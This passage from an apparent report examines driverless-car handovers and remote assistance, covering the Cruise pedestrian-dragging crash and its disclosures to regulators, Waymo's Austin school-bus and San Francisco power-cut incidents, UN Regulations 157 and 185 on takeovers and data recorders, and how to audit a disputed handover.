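The pullover was a safety routine. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and leaving a traffic lane normally makes a second collision less likely. With the woman under the car, moving at all was the most dangerous option. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction.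 One of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time.

Cruise recalled the software on 7 November 2023. According to NHTSA, the company said the defect made the car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still.

Koopman argues the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Waiting is also risky because a car stopped in a live lane can be hit from behind, as happened to the Teslas in Florida and Arizona. But when a car has just hit something other than a vehicle, there is a strong reason to keep it stopped until somebody has looked underneath.

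In a later collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child walking to school, then stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. The child got up and walked to the kerb. The NTSB reports that a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. But Waymo told Markey that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from staff. Waymo's letter does not explain how the software decides when to stay put.

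#### When the remote staff joined

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video of it, and within five seconds they had a live connection. By then the car was already pulling over. Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one assistant saw the woman on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of the two assistants whose accounts appear in the notes.

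Nobody could have approved or prevented the pullover in the twentieth of a second between the car's stop and its restart. The assistants might have been able to stop the car during the last few seconds of dragging, but neither report establishes whether they had a control to do so.

Cruise's own notes make it unclear who made the decision. Before a meeting with NHTSA, staff prepared an answer saying that Remote Assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision", which made a pullover permissible. Exponent attributes the classification to the car's software, and the timing supports this, because the car was moving before anyone could have watched a three-second video. On 16 October, Cruise told California officials that remote staff were connected while the car was moving forward and that the car had made the decision to move by itself. Both statements fit the timeline, but an official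 who heard only the first could have concluded that a person was supervising the manoeuvre.

### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that by the morning of 3 October more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the car had dragged her. Staff briefed several agencies that day. They planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Internet problems interrupted the video in at least some of the meetings. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the briefings for NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

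| Audience | What Cruise provided | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 3 October | A video ending at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | The second movement and the dragging |
| NHTSA, meeting on 3 October | An interrupted video; the full one followed that afternoon | Any spoken account of the dragging |
| NHTSA, written reports | One-day and 10-day reports, then a 30-day report on 3 November | The dragging, until the 30-day report |
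| DMV, 3 October | Probably the full video, with interruptions | Any spoken account of the dragging |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies, 3 October | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees | Nothing, on their account |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the first stop. All but one of Cruise's participants said they had shown the full version, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which account was correct. Cruise uploaded the full video to the DMV on 13 October. Eleven days later the DMV suspended its driverless permits, partly because of the omission.

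At the NHTSA meeting, an official asked whether remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and whether the sensors could. Cruise's representative answered yes to both. The second answer was true only in that a camera had recorded her legs; the software never identified a trapped person. An investigator who asks what a car "detected" needs separate answers about what its sensors recorded and what its software recognised.

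On its crash-report form, NHTSA asks for an account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the one-day report largely to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. The same paralegal filed the 10-day report, which listed no updates, without review by a lawyer. Cruise included the dragging in the 30-day report after General Motors pressed it to.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had meant to deceive them. Messages about showing the full video support that conclusion. However, the firm interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024), commenting for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The finding also does not excuse what Cruise told the press.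 Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop, and did so for hours after senior members of the team knew it had moved again.

At 3:45 am, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had dragged the woman. But the remote assistants, who had watched the crash live, were among the last people Cruise consulted, and it did not interview them until 10 October.

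### The Austin school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the 2025 school year and December, according to Texas officials quoted in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and on 10 December Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

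The problem continued after the recall. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

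The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

In this case the software had done the right thing and a human agent undid it. The agent never touched the controls, but the car was waiting for an answer and moved off after receiving one. Waymo calls this "advice, not control", which accurately describes who was steering but understates the agent's part in the decision to move.

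All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice, but his office cites this incident as a reason to doubt that. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a factual question, because it sends the question to resolve its own uncertainty. A safer design could require a second agent to confirm any answer that would release a car from a legal duty to stop.

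Markey's office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas staff may work with a foreign licence. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter when both the car and the bus were stationary. The agent may have seen an unclear or outdated picture, misread the question, or answered in haste. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, so they have some reason to be quick, but there is no evidence that this affected the answer. The company says it logs every interaction. To explain the error, investigators would need the images the agent saw and when each appeared on screen.

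The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that it is investigating another on 25 March. The NTSB's preliminary report describes a wrong answer from remote staff only on 12 January, so it does not support blaming them for the whole series.

### The San Francisco power cut

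On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

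At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a later city hearing. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the utility company where the power cut began. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its telephone line for emergency crews, so they had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars.

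A shared pool of agents works well when cars ask for help at different times. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, a car waits only those 30 seconds. If 300 cars ask at once and all 70 agents are free to help, the last car waits two and a half minutes, and any car that meets another dark signal joins the queue again. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times from that night. If every car had had its own fallback user, there would have been no such queue.

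Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks. An event that causes many cars to send requests for help can therefore make those requests harder to send.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That seems right about staffing and about when to withdraw the fleet, but the demand for human help came from the software's requests for confirmation, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that an assistant who deals with one car at a time may not see which has to move first.

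Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since started giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. That should reduce the queue in the next power cut, though an earthquake or a large fire could trigger a different type of request.

### Are driverless cars safer without the on-board handover?

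The argument for removing the human driver is based on the failures of drivers such as the two using BlueCruise. A Level 4 car has to handle every urgent situation itself, so it never depends on a distracted person to brake.

The best independent evidence comes from an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving automated vehicles, but the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read each driverless crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash.

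On that basis, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, which counts against the idea that cautious robotaxis cause such collisions by braking unexpectedly.

The method could err in either direction. People do not report every crash they should, so the human rate is probably too low and Waymo's true advantage may be larger. But companies describe their own crashes, and a bland description could make a serious collision look minor. The result covers only Waymo's driverless cars and cannot be extended to Tesla's or Cruise's robotaxis. In its letter, Waymo claims a bigger advantage for severe crashes, with 90% fewer causing serious injury or worse over 127 million miles by its own figures.

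Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis in effect still have human drivers, who now work remotely, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. Teoh and colleagues partly answer this, because their crash rate covers the car and its remote staff together and so would include collisions that remote staff caused.

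But crash rates leave out much of what went wrong in Austin and San Francisco. A robotaxi doesn't raise the crash rate when it passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child or holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Such failures are to be expected with remote assistance, because the cars ask for help with unusual situations and mostly avoid collisions by themselves.

Remote assistants also have less context than a driver. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early to catch up, a Waymo agent joins a scene in the middle and leaves seconds later. But the car can often wait for an agent, which gives the agent an advantage over a driver facing a takeover request. The Austin agent could have spent another ten seconds looking at the bus at no risk to anyone. For Waymo, the evidence favours removing the on-board handover, provided the company and its regulators treat the remote answer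 as a safety-critical decision.

### Rules on remote staff

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Markey's office reported its findings in March 2026. No national rule limited latency, set a minimum number of staff per car or required staff to hold a qualification. The federal crash-reporting order does not cover an incident like the one on 12 January, which involved no crash.

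Some narrower requirements exist. Zoox says in its letter that its training follows a California DMV regulation, § 227.38(f). NHTSA has also granted Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets conditions on training and reporting. Otherwise, companies can follow a voluntary 2023 guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. In 2025, Waymo paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit it against the guide. The audit, which preceded the wrong answer in Austin in January 2026, confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the guide.

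Regulators also lack basic data. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help or how often the answer changes what the car does. Waymo called this information confidential and argued that the total number of requests reveals little, since its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies. That is a fair point about the total, but not about how often an answer released a waiting car or what share of those answers were wrong. Regulators could learn a good deal about safety from those figures without learning much about the software.

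Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey also wants federal oversight. His office said he would introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for latency and for remote staff's location and qualifications. Rules on location and latency would not have prevented the error in Austin, where the agent was in the United States, or the queue in San Francisco. Requiring companies to show that they can answer their whole fleet in an emergency would address the queue more directly.

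## The United Nations rules on handover and on recording it

Few binding rules cover remote assistants, but international rules have covered handovers inside the car since 2021. Governments negotiate these rules in UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two much broader instruments for vehicles at Level 3 and above, a global technical regulation (GTR No. 26) and UN Regulation 185. Regulation 157 sets numerical values for most steps of a takeover, while the new instruments let manufacturers choose most of the values but require them to convince an authority that their choices are safe.

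### Regulation 157: at least ten seconds, then a controlled stop

UN Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text, which the automotive data service MarkLines reproduces, limited the system to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. While active, the system has to manage every situation instead of the driver, including its own failures. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's blog post, is therefore wrong to group the regulation with the rules on driver assistance.

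The system must issue a takeover request early enough for a safe handover. When it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, the request must leave the car time to stop before that point if nobody responds. When the reason is unforeseen or a fault, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The warning must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a controlled stop with its hazard lights on, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

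At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. The regulation aims to keep braking during the stop to 4 m/s² or less, and at that rate the car needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres. A request about the end of a motorway therefore has to start at least 524 metres before it. An obstacle may appear much closer, in which case the system has to make an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

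The system must also check that the driver is present and available. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the belt. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two different signs of this, such as blinking, a head movement or an input to the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds and then sleep through the warning and the request. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 kilometres before it began to stop, which is tolerable only because it is doing all the driving.

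During a takeover request, holding the wheel ends automated driving only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, from a gaze at the road or mirrors or a head turned towards the driving task. Drivers can also switch the system off with a button or override it by steering. Pressing the brake or accelerator ends automated driving only if the driver is holding the wheel, and otherwise leads to a takeover request. A driver with a foot on the accelerator and no hand on the wheel, like the one at Key Largo, would get a takeover request.

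Once the driver has ended automated driving, the car must not switch to lane centring by itself. The driver in the invented motorway case assumed that it had done so. That assumption would be wrong in any approved car, but the rule does not ensure that drivers know this.

#### What the recorder stores

Under Regulation 157, the DSSAD makes an entry when any of these things happens:

- The system starts, or the driver ends it with the button, steering, brake or accelerator.
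- The system issues a takeover request. The entry gives the reason, for example a planned event, an unplanned one, an unavailable driver or a fault.
- The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The car starts its controlled stop.
- The system or the car has a severe failure.
- The car detects a collision, or something triggers the event data recorder.

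Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second, and the software version. The list includes no images or position data. An investigator can calculate how long the driver took to end automated driving, but can't tell when the driver first looked up or touched the wheel.

### The legal status of the 2026 rules

The two new instruments share most of their technical content but have different legal effects. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. WP.29 established it by vote, and according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so has to explain why in writing. No part of the regulation binds manufacturers until a country makes it law.

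Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Countries that apply the regulation will recognise each other's approvals. It is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day it is adopted, which is expected to be about 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date "roughly one month" after the June vote, which does not fit that procedure.

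The official guidance on interpreting the rules will probably come later still. Its adoption is planned for March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules. Authorities may therefore have only draft guidance during Regulation 185's first two months.

### Who has to be ready, and how the car checks

The new rules divide automated driving features into two types. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, like today's Level 3 systems, and ADSF-2 features must work without one. One car can have both, for instance a feature that asks the driver to take over on a motorway and another that parks the car with nobody inside.

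*The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide to the official proposals by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a feature with a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, partly to prevent mode confusion. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* adds that warnings must be timely and understandable. Passengers in a vehicle without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop.

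Several other provisions bear on mode confusion. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the January 2026 draft required immediate feedback on whether an attempt to switch on a feature had succeeded. Manufacturers also have to guard against foreseeable misuse; Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. Under a proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the information a user needs to take over has to be displayed continuously, for example through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. A whole dashboard that changes colour would be much harder to miss than a small grey icon or the small green text on the McCain's console.

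The rules call a ready user "suitably engaged". The adopted wording bases this on contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area". A proposed explanation, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, defines this area as the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. A look at just one of these may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation.

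Like Ford's driver monitoring, that test could count a look at a phone held above the steering wheel as a look at the road. A driver holding the phone in one hand and the wheel in the other could pass both parts. The manufacturer would still have to show in its safety case that its monitoring works. Regulation 157's attention check is hardly stronger, since it also relies on eye or head direction.

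#### Changes that governments already want

In September and October 2026, before Regulation 185 entered into force, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the campaign group European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to how the system hands control back. The table compares these proposals with the two regulations.

| Part of the takeover | Regulation 157 | Regulation 185, as adopted | Proposed change |
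|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the car starts its own stop | At least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | No fixed number | Stop if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out |
| Warnings | Intensify within 4 seconds | No set pattern | Visual signal plus sound or vibration, which intensifies if the user is slow |
| Sign that the user is ready | Holds the wheel and is attentive | Touches the wheel and looks at the relevant area | Can reach the controls, looks at several areas if needed, and has responded appropriately |
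| Films or games that the car allows only during automated driving | Stop at the takeover request | No automatic stop | Stop when the handback starts |

In three of the four rows, the proposal would add something that Regulation 157 already has in some form, but without the regulation's numbers. The proposals use "an expected time" where Regulation 157 specifies 4 seconds.

Another proposal would define when a handback begins, which the five sponsors point out is unclear in the adopted text. A car may tell its user that the motorway ends in two minutes and ask for a takeover one minute later. The sponsors want the first message to count only as advance notice. Otherwise, one manufacturer could measure takeover time from the notice and another from the request, and their figures would not be comparable.

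The sponsors also want the car to keep safe control until the handback is complete, reducing its own steering and braking gradually as the user takes over. If the vehicle starts to respond unsafely, the system could increase its control again. This would help in the seconds after a takeover, when drivers may be holding the wheel but not yet driving steadily. One drawback is that the user and the system would both be steering for a time, as in the shared-control design that George and colleagues tested. A user who felt the wheel push back might also think the takeover had failed. If WP.29 accepts this proposal, the recorder should log how much of the steering came from the user and how much from the system.

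### What the new recorder has to keep

Vehicles under both new instruments must have a DSSAD. The working group on recorders explained in 2022 that its main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. The record can also be used for other purposes, including deciding liability (GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022)).

The recorder stores two kinds of data, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. The first is time-stamped events, such as when a feature is activated or deactivated, exits from the operational design domain, and fallback responses. The second is a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. The drafters moved the guidance into annexes of the two instruments.

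The series around a trigger must include images. In earlier drafts, the field for whether images were compulsory was blank. In April 2026, the working groups agreed to make them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, approved the last amendments in May, and the final June version included changes to the recording requirements (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026)).

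Images would have settled several questions that the crash records in earlier cases left open, such as how visible an obstacle was to a car's cameras. Seven seconds is longer than the two that Ford's BlueCruise module kept, but shorter than the 10 that a driver has to respond under Regulation 157. If a crash happened late in a takeover, the images could therefore begin after the takeover request.

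### One failed takeover in the record

An invented case shows what the entries would contain. A man is reading a tablet while his car drives itself along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. The rain becomes too heavy for the system, which signals him to take over. He puts a hand on the wheel but keeps reading. The car waits the full 10 seconds, then brakes at 3 m/s² and stops in its lane after 10 seconds and 150 metres of braking. A van hits it from behind 25 seconds after it stops.

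| Time | Event | Regulation 157 entry | Regulation 185 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:40:00 | Takeover request | Takeover request, unplanned event | Exit from the operational design domain |
| 21:40:06 | Hand on the wheel, eyes on the tablet | None | No event entry |
| 21:40:10 | Car begins to stop | Start of the controlled stop | Fallback response |
| 21:40:20 | Car is stationary in its lane | None | Deactivation, if the feature ends here |
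| 21:40:45 | Van hits the car | Collision, if the recorder is still running | Measurements, and images from 21:40:38 to 21:40:52, if the recorder is still running |

The Regulation 157 entries would prove that the car issued a takeover request, waited 10 seconds and began to stop, but they would not show that the man had touched the wheel. He might honestly tell the police that he had taken over, and the log would not explain why the car had not treated his action as a takeover. One of the autumn proposals would help him at the time by requiring the car to tell the user promptly that the handback had ended and why.

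The images would begin 38 seconds after the request and show a stationary car in the rain. Even if they began earlier, images of the road would not show where he had been looking. A second trigger at the takeover request would capture the missing 38 seconds, but it would require more storage and produce more recordings of people who have done nothing wrong.

It is also unclear whether the collision would be recorded at all. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on unresolved questions about the mitigated risk condition, including what the DSSAD must record once the car has reached it. If recording ends when the car stops, the record could omit a later collision, even if that was the most serious event. Other drivers hit two stationary Teslas in 2025, which shows that such collisions can happen, whatever had made the cars stop.

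The rules also contain little on whether the lane was a good place to stop. Canada has proposed listing the possible resting positions (in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space) and requiring the system to select one. In July, the guidance's drafters deferred deciding how to treat a stopping place that contributes to a later collision. In the San Francisco crash, Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, whereas the car in this invented crash should have tried to reach the shoulder.

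### Access, retention and Level 2 cars

Sidley says that the draft global regulation requires an electronic interface for retrieving the data, standard formats, protection against manipulation, and information from the manufacturer on how to interpret the output. Police would therefore have a way to read the record, which they lacked for the BlueCruise module. Who may demand the record is a harder question, because Regulation 157 makes the data available "subject to requirements of national and regional law". A victim's right to see an entry can therefore depend on the country where the crash happened.

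Retention also varies with national law. Under Regulation 157, a full recorder overwrites its oldest entries first, and a note to the text gives 2,500 entries as an example of the capacity needed for six months of use. Continuous data and images take up far more space, so it matters what triggers their recording. Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers argued in May 2026 that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for lorries whose recorders have to keep data for several months. Each hard stop could overwrite an older, more important recording.

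The rules also have a gap on remote assistance. A British paper of October 2026 suggests considering new requirements for what a car does when the remote help it expects does not arrive. Cars had this problem during San Francisco's power cut. WP.29's working group has listed remote assistance, the handback procedure and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance for a second phase. The group first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft proposals are due by January 2029.

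Level 2 cars fall outside all of these rules, although most of the crashes described in earlier sections involved them. A proposal to amend UN Regulation 160, on event data recorders, would cover part of the gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), the recorder would store the following data, among others:

- the status of the Level 2 system
- distraction and drowsiness warnings
- the accelerator pedal and engine throttle as separate items
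- estimated time to collision

Automatic emergency braking would also trigger recording. With such data, investigators at San Antonio could have read from the police's download whether BlueCruise was on, which is close to what the NTSB recommended for American cars. Separate pedal and throttle data would help distinguish a driver pressing the pedal from a command by the software. The proposal also adds a timer for synchronising the data, which may make it easier to align the crash recorder's data with other records.

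The benefit would come slowly, because the working group scheduled this step for March 2027 and the proposed transitional provisions run until 1 September 2033. The amendment would also have no direct force in the United States, which is not a party to the 1958 agreement.

### Germany, the United Kingdom and China

Germany required recording before Regulation 157 existed. Section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, requires cars with highly or fully automated functions to store the time and satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system. They must also store this when the system asks the driver to take over or has a technical fault. The police and other traffic authorities can request the data, and the vehicle's keeper has to arrange its release to people who need it for a claim after an accident. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years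 if the car was in an accident.

German law therefore settles the questions of access and retention that the UN rules leave open, though its record is less detailed than Regulation 157's. That record shows where each handover happened but not how the driver responded. For driverless vehicles, a 2021 addition to the Act extends the record to commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, and to the delay in the connection. In a case like the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, German investigators could ask for the message the agent sent.

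The law also treats the person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver throughout. The driver may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request or when it obviously can no longer handle the driving.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised feature is engaged. After a takeover request, the protection lasts until the person takes control or the time allowed for doing so runs out, whichever comes first. The rules for authorising a feature are meant to ensure that the person can perceive the request and has enough time to respond.

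In the invented case, the reader would have been protected until the period ended and could have been answerable for the car's driving after that, even though he never drove it. This rule gives people a strong reason to respond, but it makes a one-second uncertainty in a time stamp legally important. It is also harsh on someone who touched the wheel and thought they had taken over. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape Britain's technical requirements, while the Act supplies the rules on authorisation, licensing and use. Much of the detail still depended on secondary legislation when he wrote in July.

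China has had a mandatory recorder standard for automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, since 1 January 2026. Like the UN rules, it requires both time-stamped events and data recorded around a collision. It covers cars with automated driving, so it would not have applied to the Level 2 system in the Xiaomi SU7 that crashed in Anhui, even if it had been in force then. A Chinese representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the country's wider rule on automated driving builds on the global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Chinese rule may therefore include some of the specific requirements that Regulation 185 leaves out.

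### Should the rules set numbers?

The new instruments require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence. A Japanese official who co-chairs the working group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on this argument, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supported this approach in its comments on the draft (AAMVA (2026)).

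There are good reasons not to set a fixed minimum takeover time. The takeover experiments found no single time budget that suits every driver and situation, and a legal minimum can become the time that every manufacturer provides. A minimum can also stay in force after the conditions it was written for have changed. WP.29 wrote the 10-second minimum for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and kept it when it raised the limit to 130 km/h. The same rules also have to cover lorries, private cars and robotaxis, and a takeover time has no meaning for a robotaxi with no driver's seat.

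A required outcome is harder to check. Comparison with a careful human driver works reasonably well for braking or keeping a safe distance, but it does not help determine how long a handback should take, because human drivers do not normally hand over control to someone who has been reading. The manufacturer therefore has to assume how quickly people will respond. Boeing made such an assumption for MCAS, and it was wrong.

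The quality of the evidence then becomes critical. Draft guidance says that participants in user tests should represent the people who will use the system, and that manufacturers should not test only engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to explain the number of participants they chose. But the drafters removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods from a separate passage on how much testing of the fallback response is "sufficient". A small test can easily include none of the drivers who are slowest to respond. Britain has also identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, so two authorities could assess the same system differently.

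Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its rules, because federal safety standards have to be specific and objective. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on remote assistance, user interfaces and behaviour after a crash.

The new rules already contain some numbers, such as the 7 seconds of images on each side of a trigger, and could set some for the handback too. They could specify a minimum time before the car stops waiting for the user, a deadline for a stronger warning and exactly when the request begins. Authorities could then test against these requirements and compare records from different manufacturers. The manufacturer would still have to prove that its own users need no longer than the minimum. Governments agreed on such figures in Regulation 157, and Regulation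 185 would be stronger if it kept them for features that depend on a fallback user.

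## How to audit a handover

Regulators can require a car to keep records, but someone still has to interpret them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) borrows three questions from industries such as aviation that investigate accidents routinely: what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. An auditor can answer the first with a control timeline. To answer the other two, the auditor needs to make separate judgements about the system's authority, the time budget and the clarity of the system's signals.

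In an invented example, a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) while its driver reads a tablet. A lorry has broken down with one corner in the car's lane. The system detects the lorry but cannot determine whether there is room to pass, so it issues a takeover request. The car hits the lorry ten seconds after detecting it.

The system's shutdown and the driver's turn of the wheel were 0.4 seconds apart, and the driver and the manufacturer disagree about which came first. The driver says that the car stopped steering just before she turned the wheel, which would mean that the system stopped driving during its own takeover request. The manufacturer says that she had already taken control by steering, and that the system switched off in response, as designed.

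### Securing and listing the evidence

The auditor's first job is to preserve the evidence, because a repair or software update can destroy data. *Self-driving cars and criminal liability*, a guide by the law firm Law & More, tells drivers to check that somebody has secured the data before either takes place. It also tells them to find out which software version was installed, which warnings the system gave and when the driver responded.

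An auditor should disconnect the car from the mobile network before switching on any of its computers, because starting one can set off an update, as it could have done in the Key Largo case. The auditor should then copy each memory and work from the copy. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, will reveal any later change. A custody record should state who held each item, when, and which tool they used to read it. The auditor should also ask the manufacturer in writing to preserve the copies on its servers.

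The auditor then lists every source, including any that turn out to be empty. An empty source can be a finding in itself, as Ford's blank BlueCruise module was. For the invented crash, the list would include the driver's statement, the damage and these recordings:

| Source | Timing | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation event log | One reading a second | Police |
| Automation computer | Ten readings a second, on its own clock | Manufacturer |
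| Cabin camera | Video, on the automation computer's clock | Manufacturer |
| Event data recorder | Ten readings a second, timed from the impact | Police |
| Dashcam in a following car | 25 frames a second | That car's owner |

### Aligning the clocks

The automation event log cannot settle the dispute over whether the system switched off before the driver steered. It shows the automation on and the steering wheel straight at 7 seconds, then the automation off and the wheel at an angle at 8 seconds. The system actually switched off at 7.3 seconds and the driver steered at 7.7, but the log would be identical if she had steered at 7.3 and the system had switched off at 7.7.

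If a log takes one reading per second, two events 0.4 seconds apart with random timing will fall between the same two readings 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, a reading falls between the events and reveals their order. To be sure of the order, a log needs a reading at least every 0.4 seconds. A log that writes an entry for each event can round the times to whole seconds and still preserve the order, provided it stores the entries in sequence.

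The other two logs are ten times finer, but they run on different clocks. The automation computer's clock is half a second fast.

| | System switches off | Driver steers | Who appears to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks assumed to agree | 7.8 s | 7.7 s | Driver, by 0.1 s |
| Clocks aligned | 7.3 s | 7.7 s | System, by 0.4 s |

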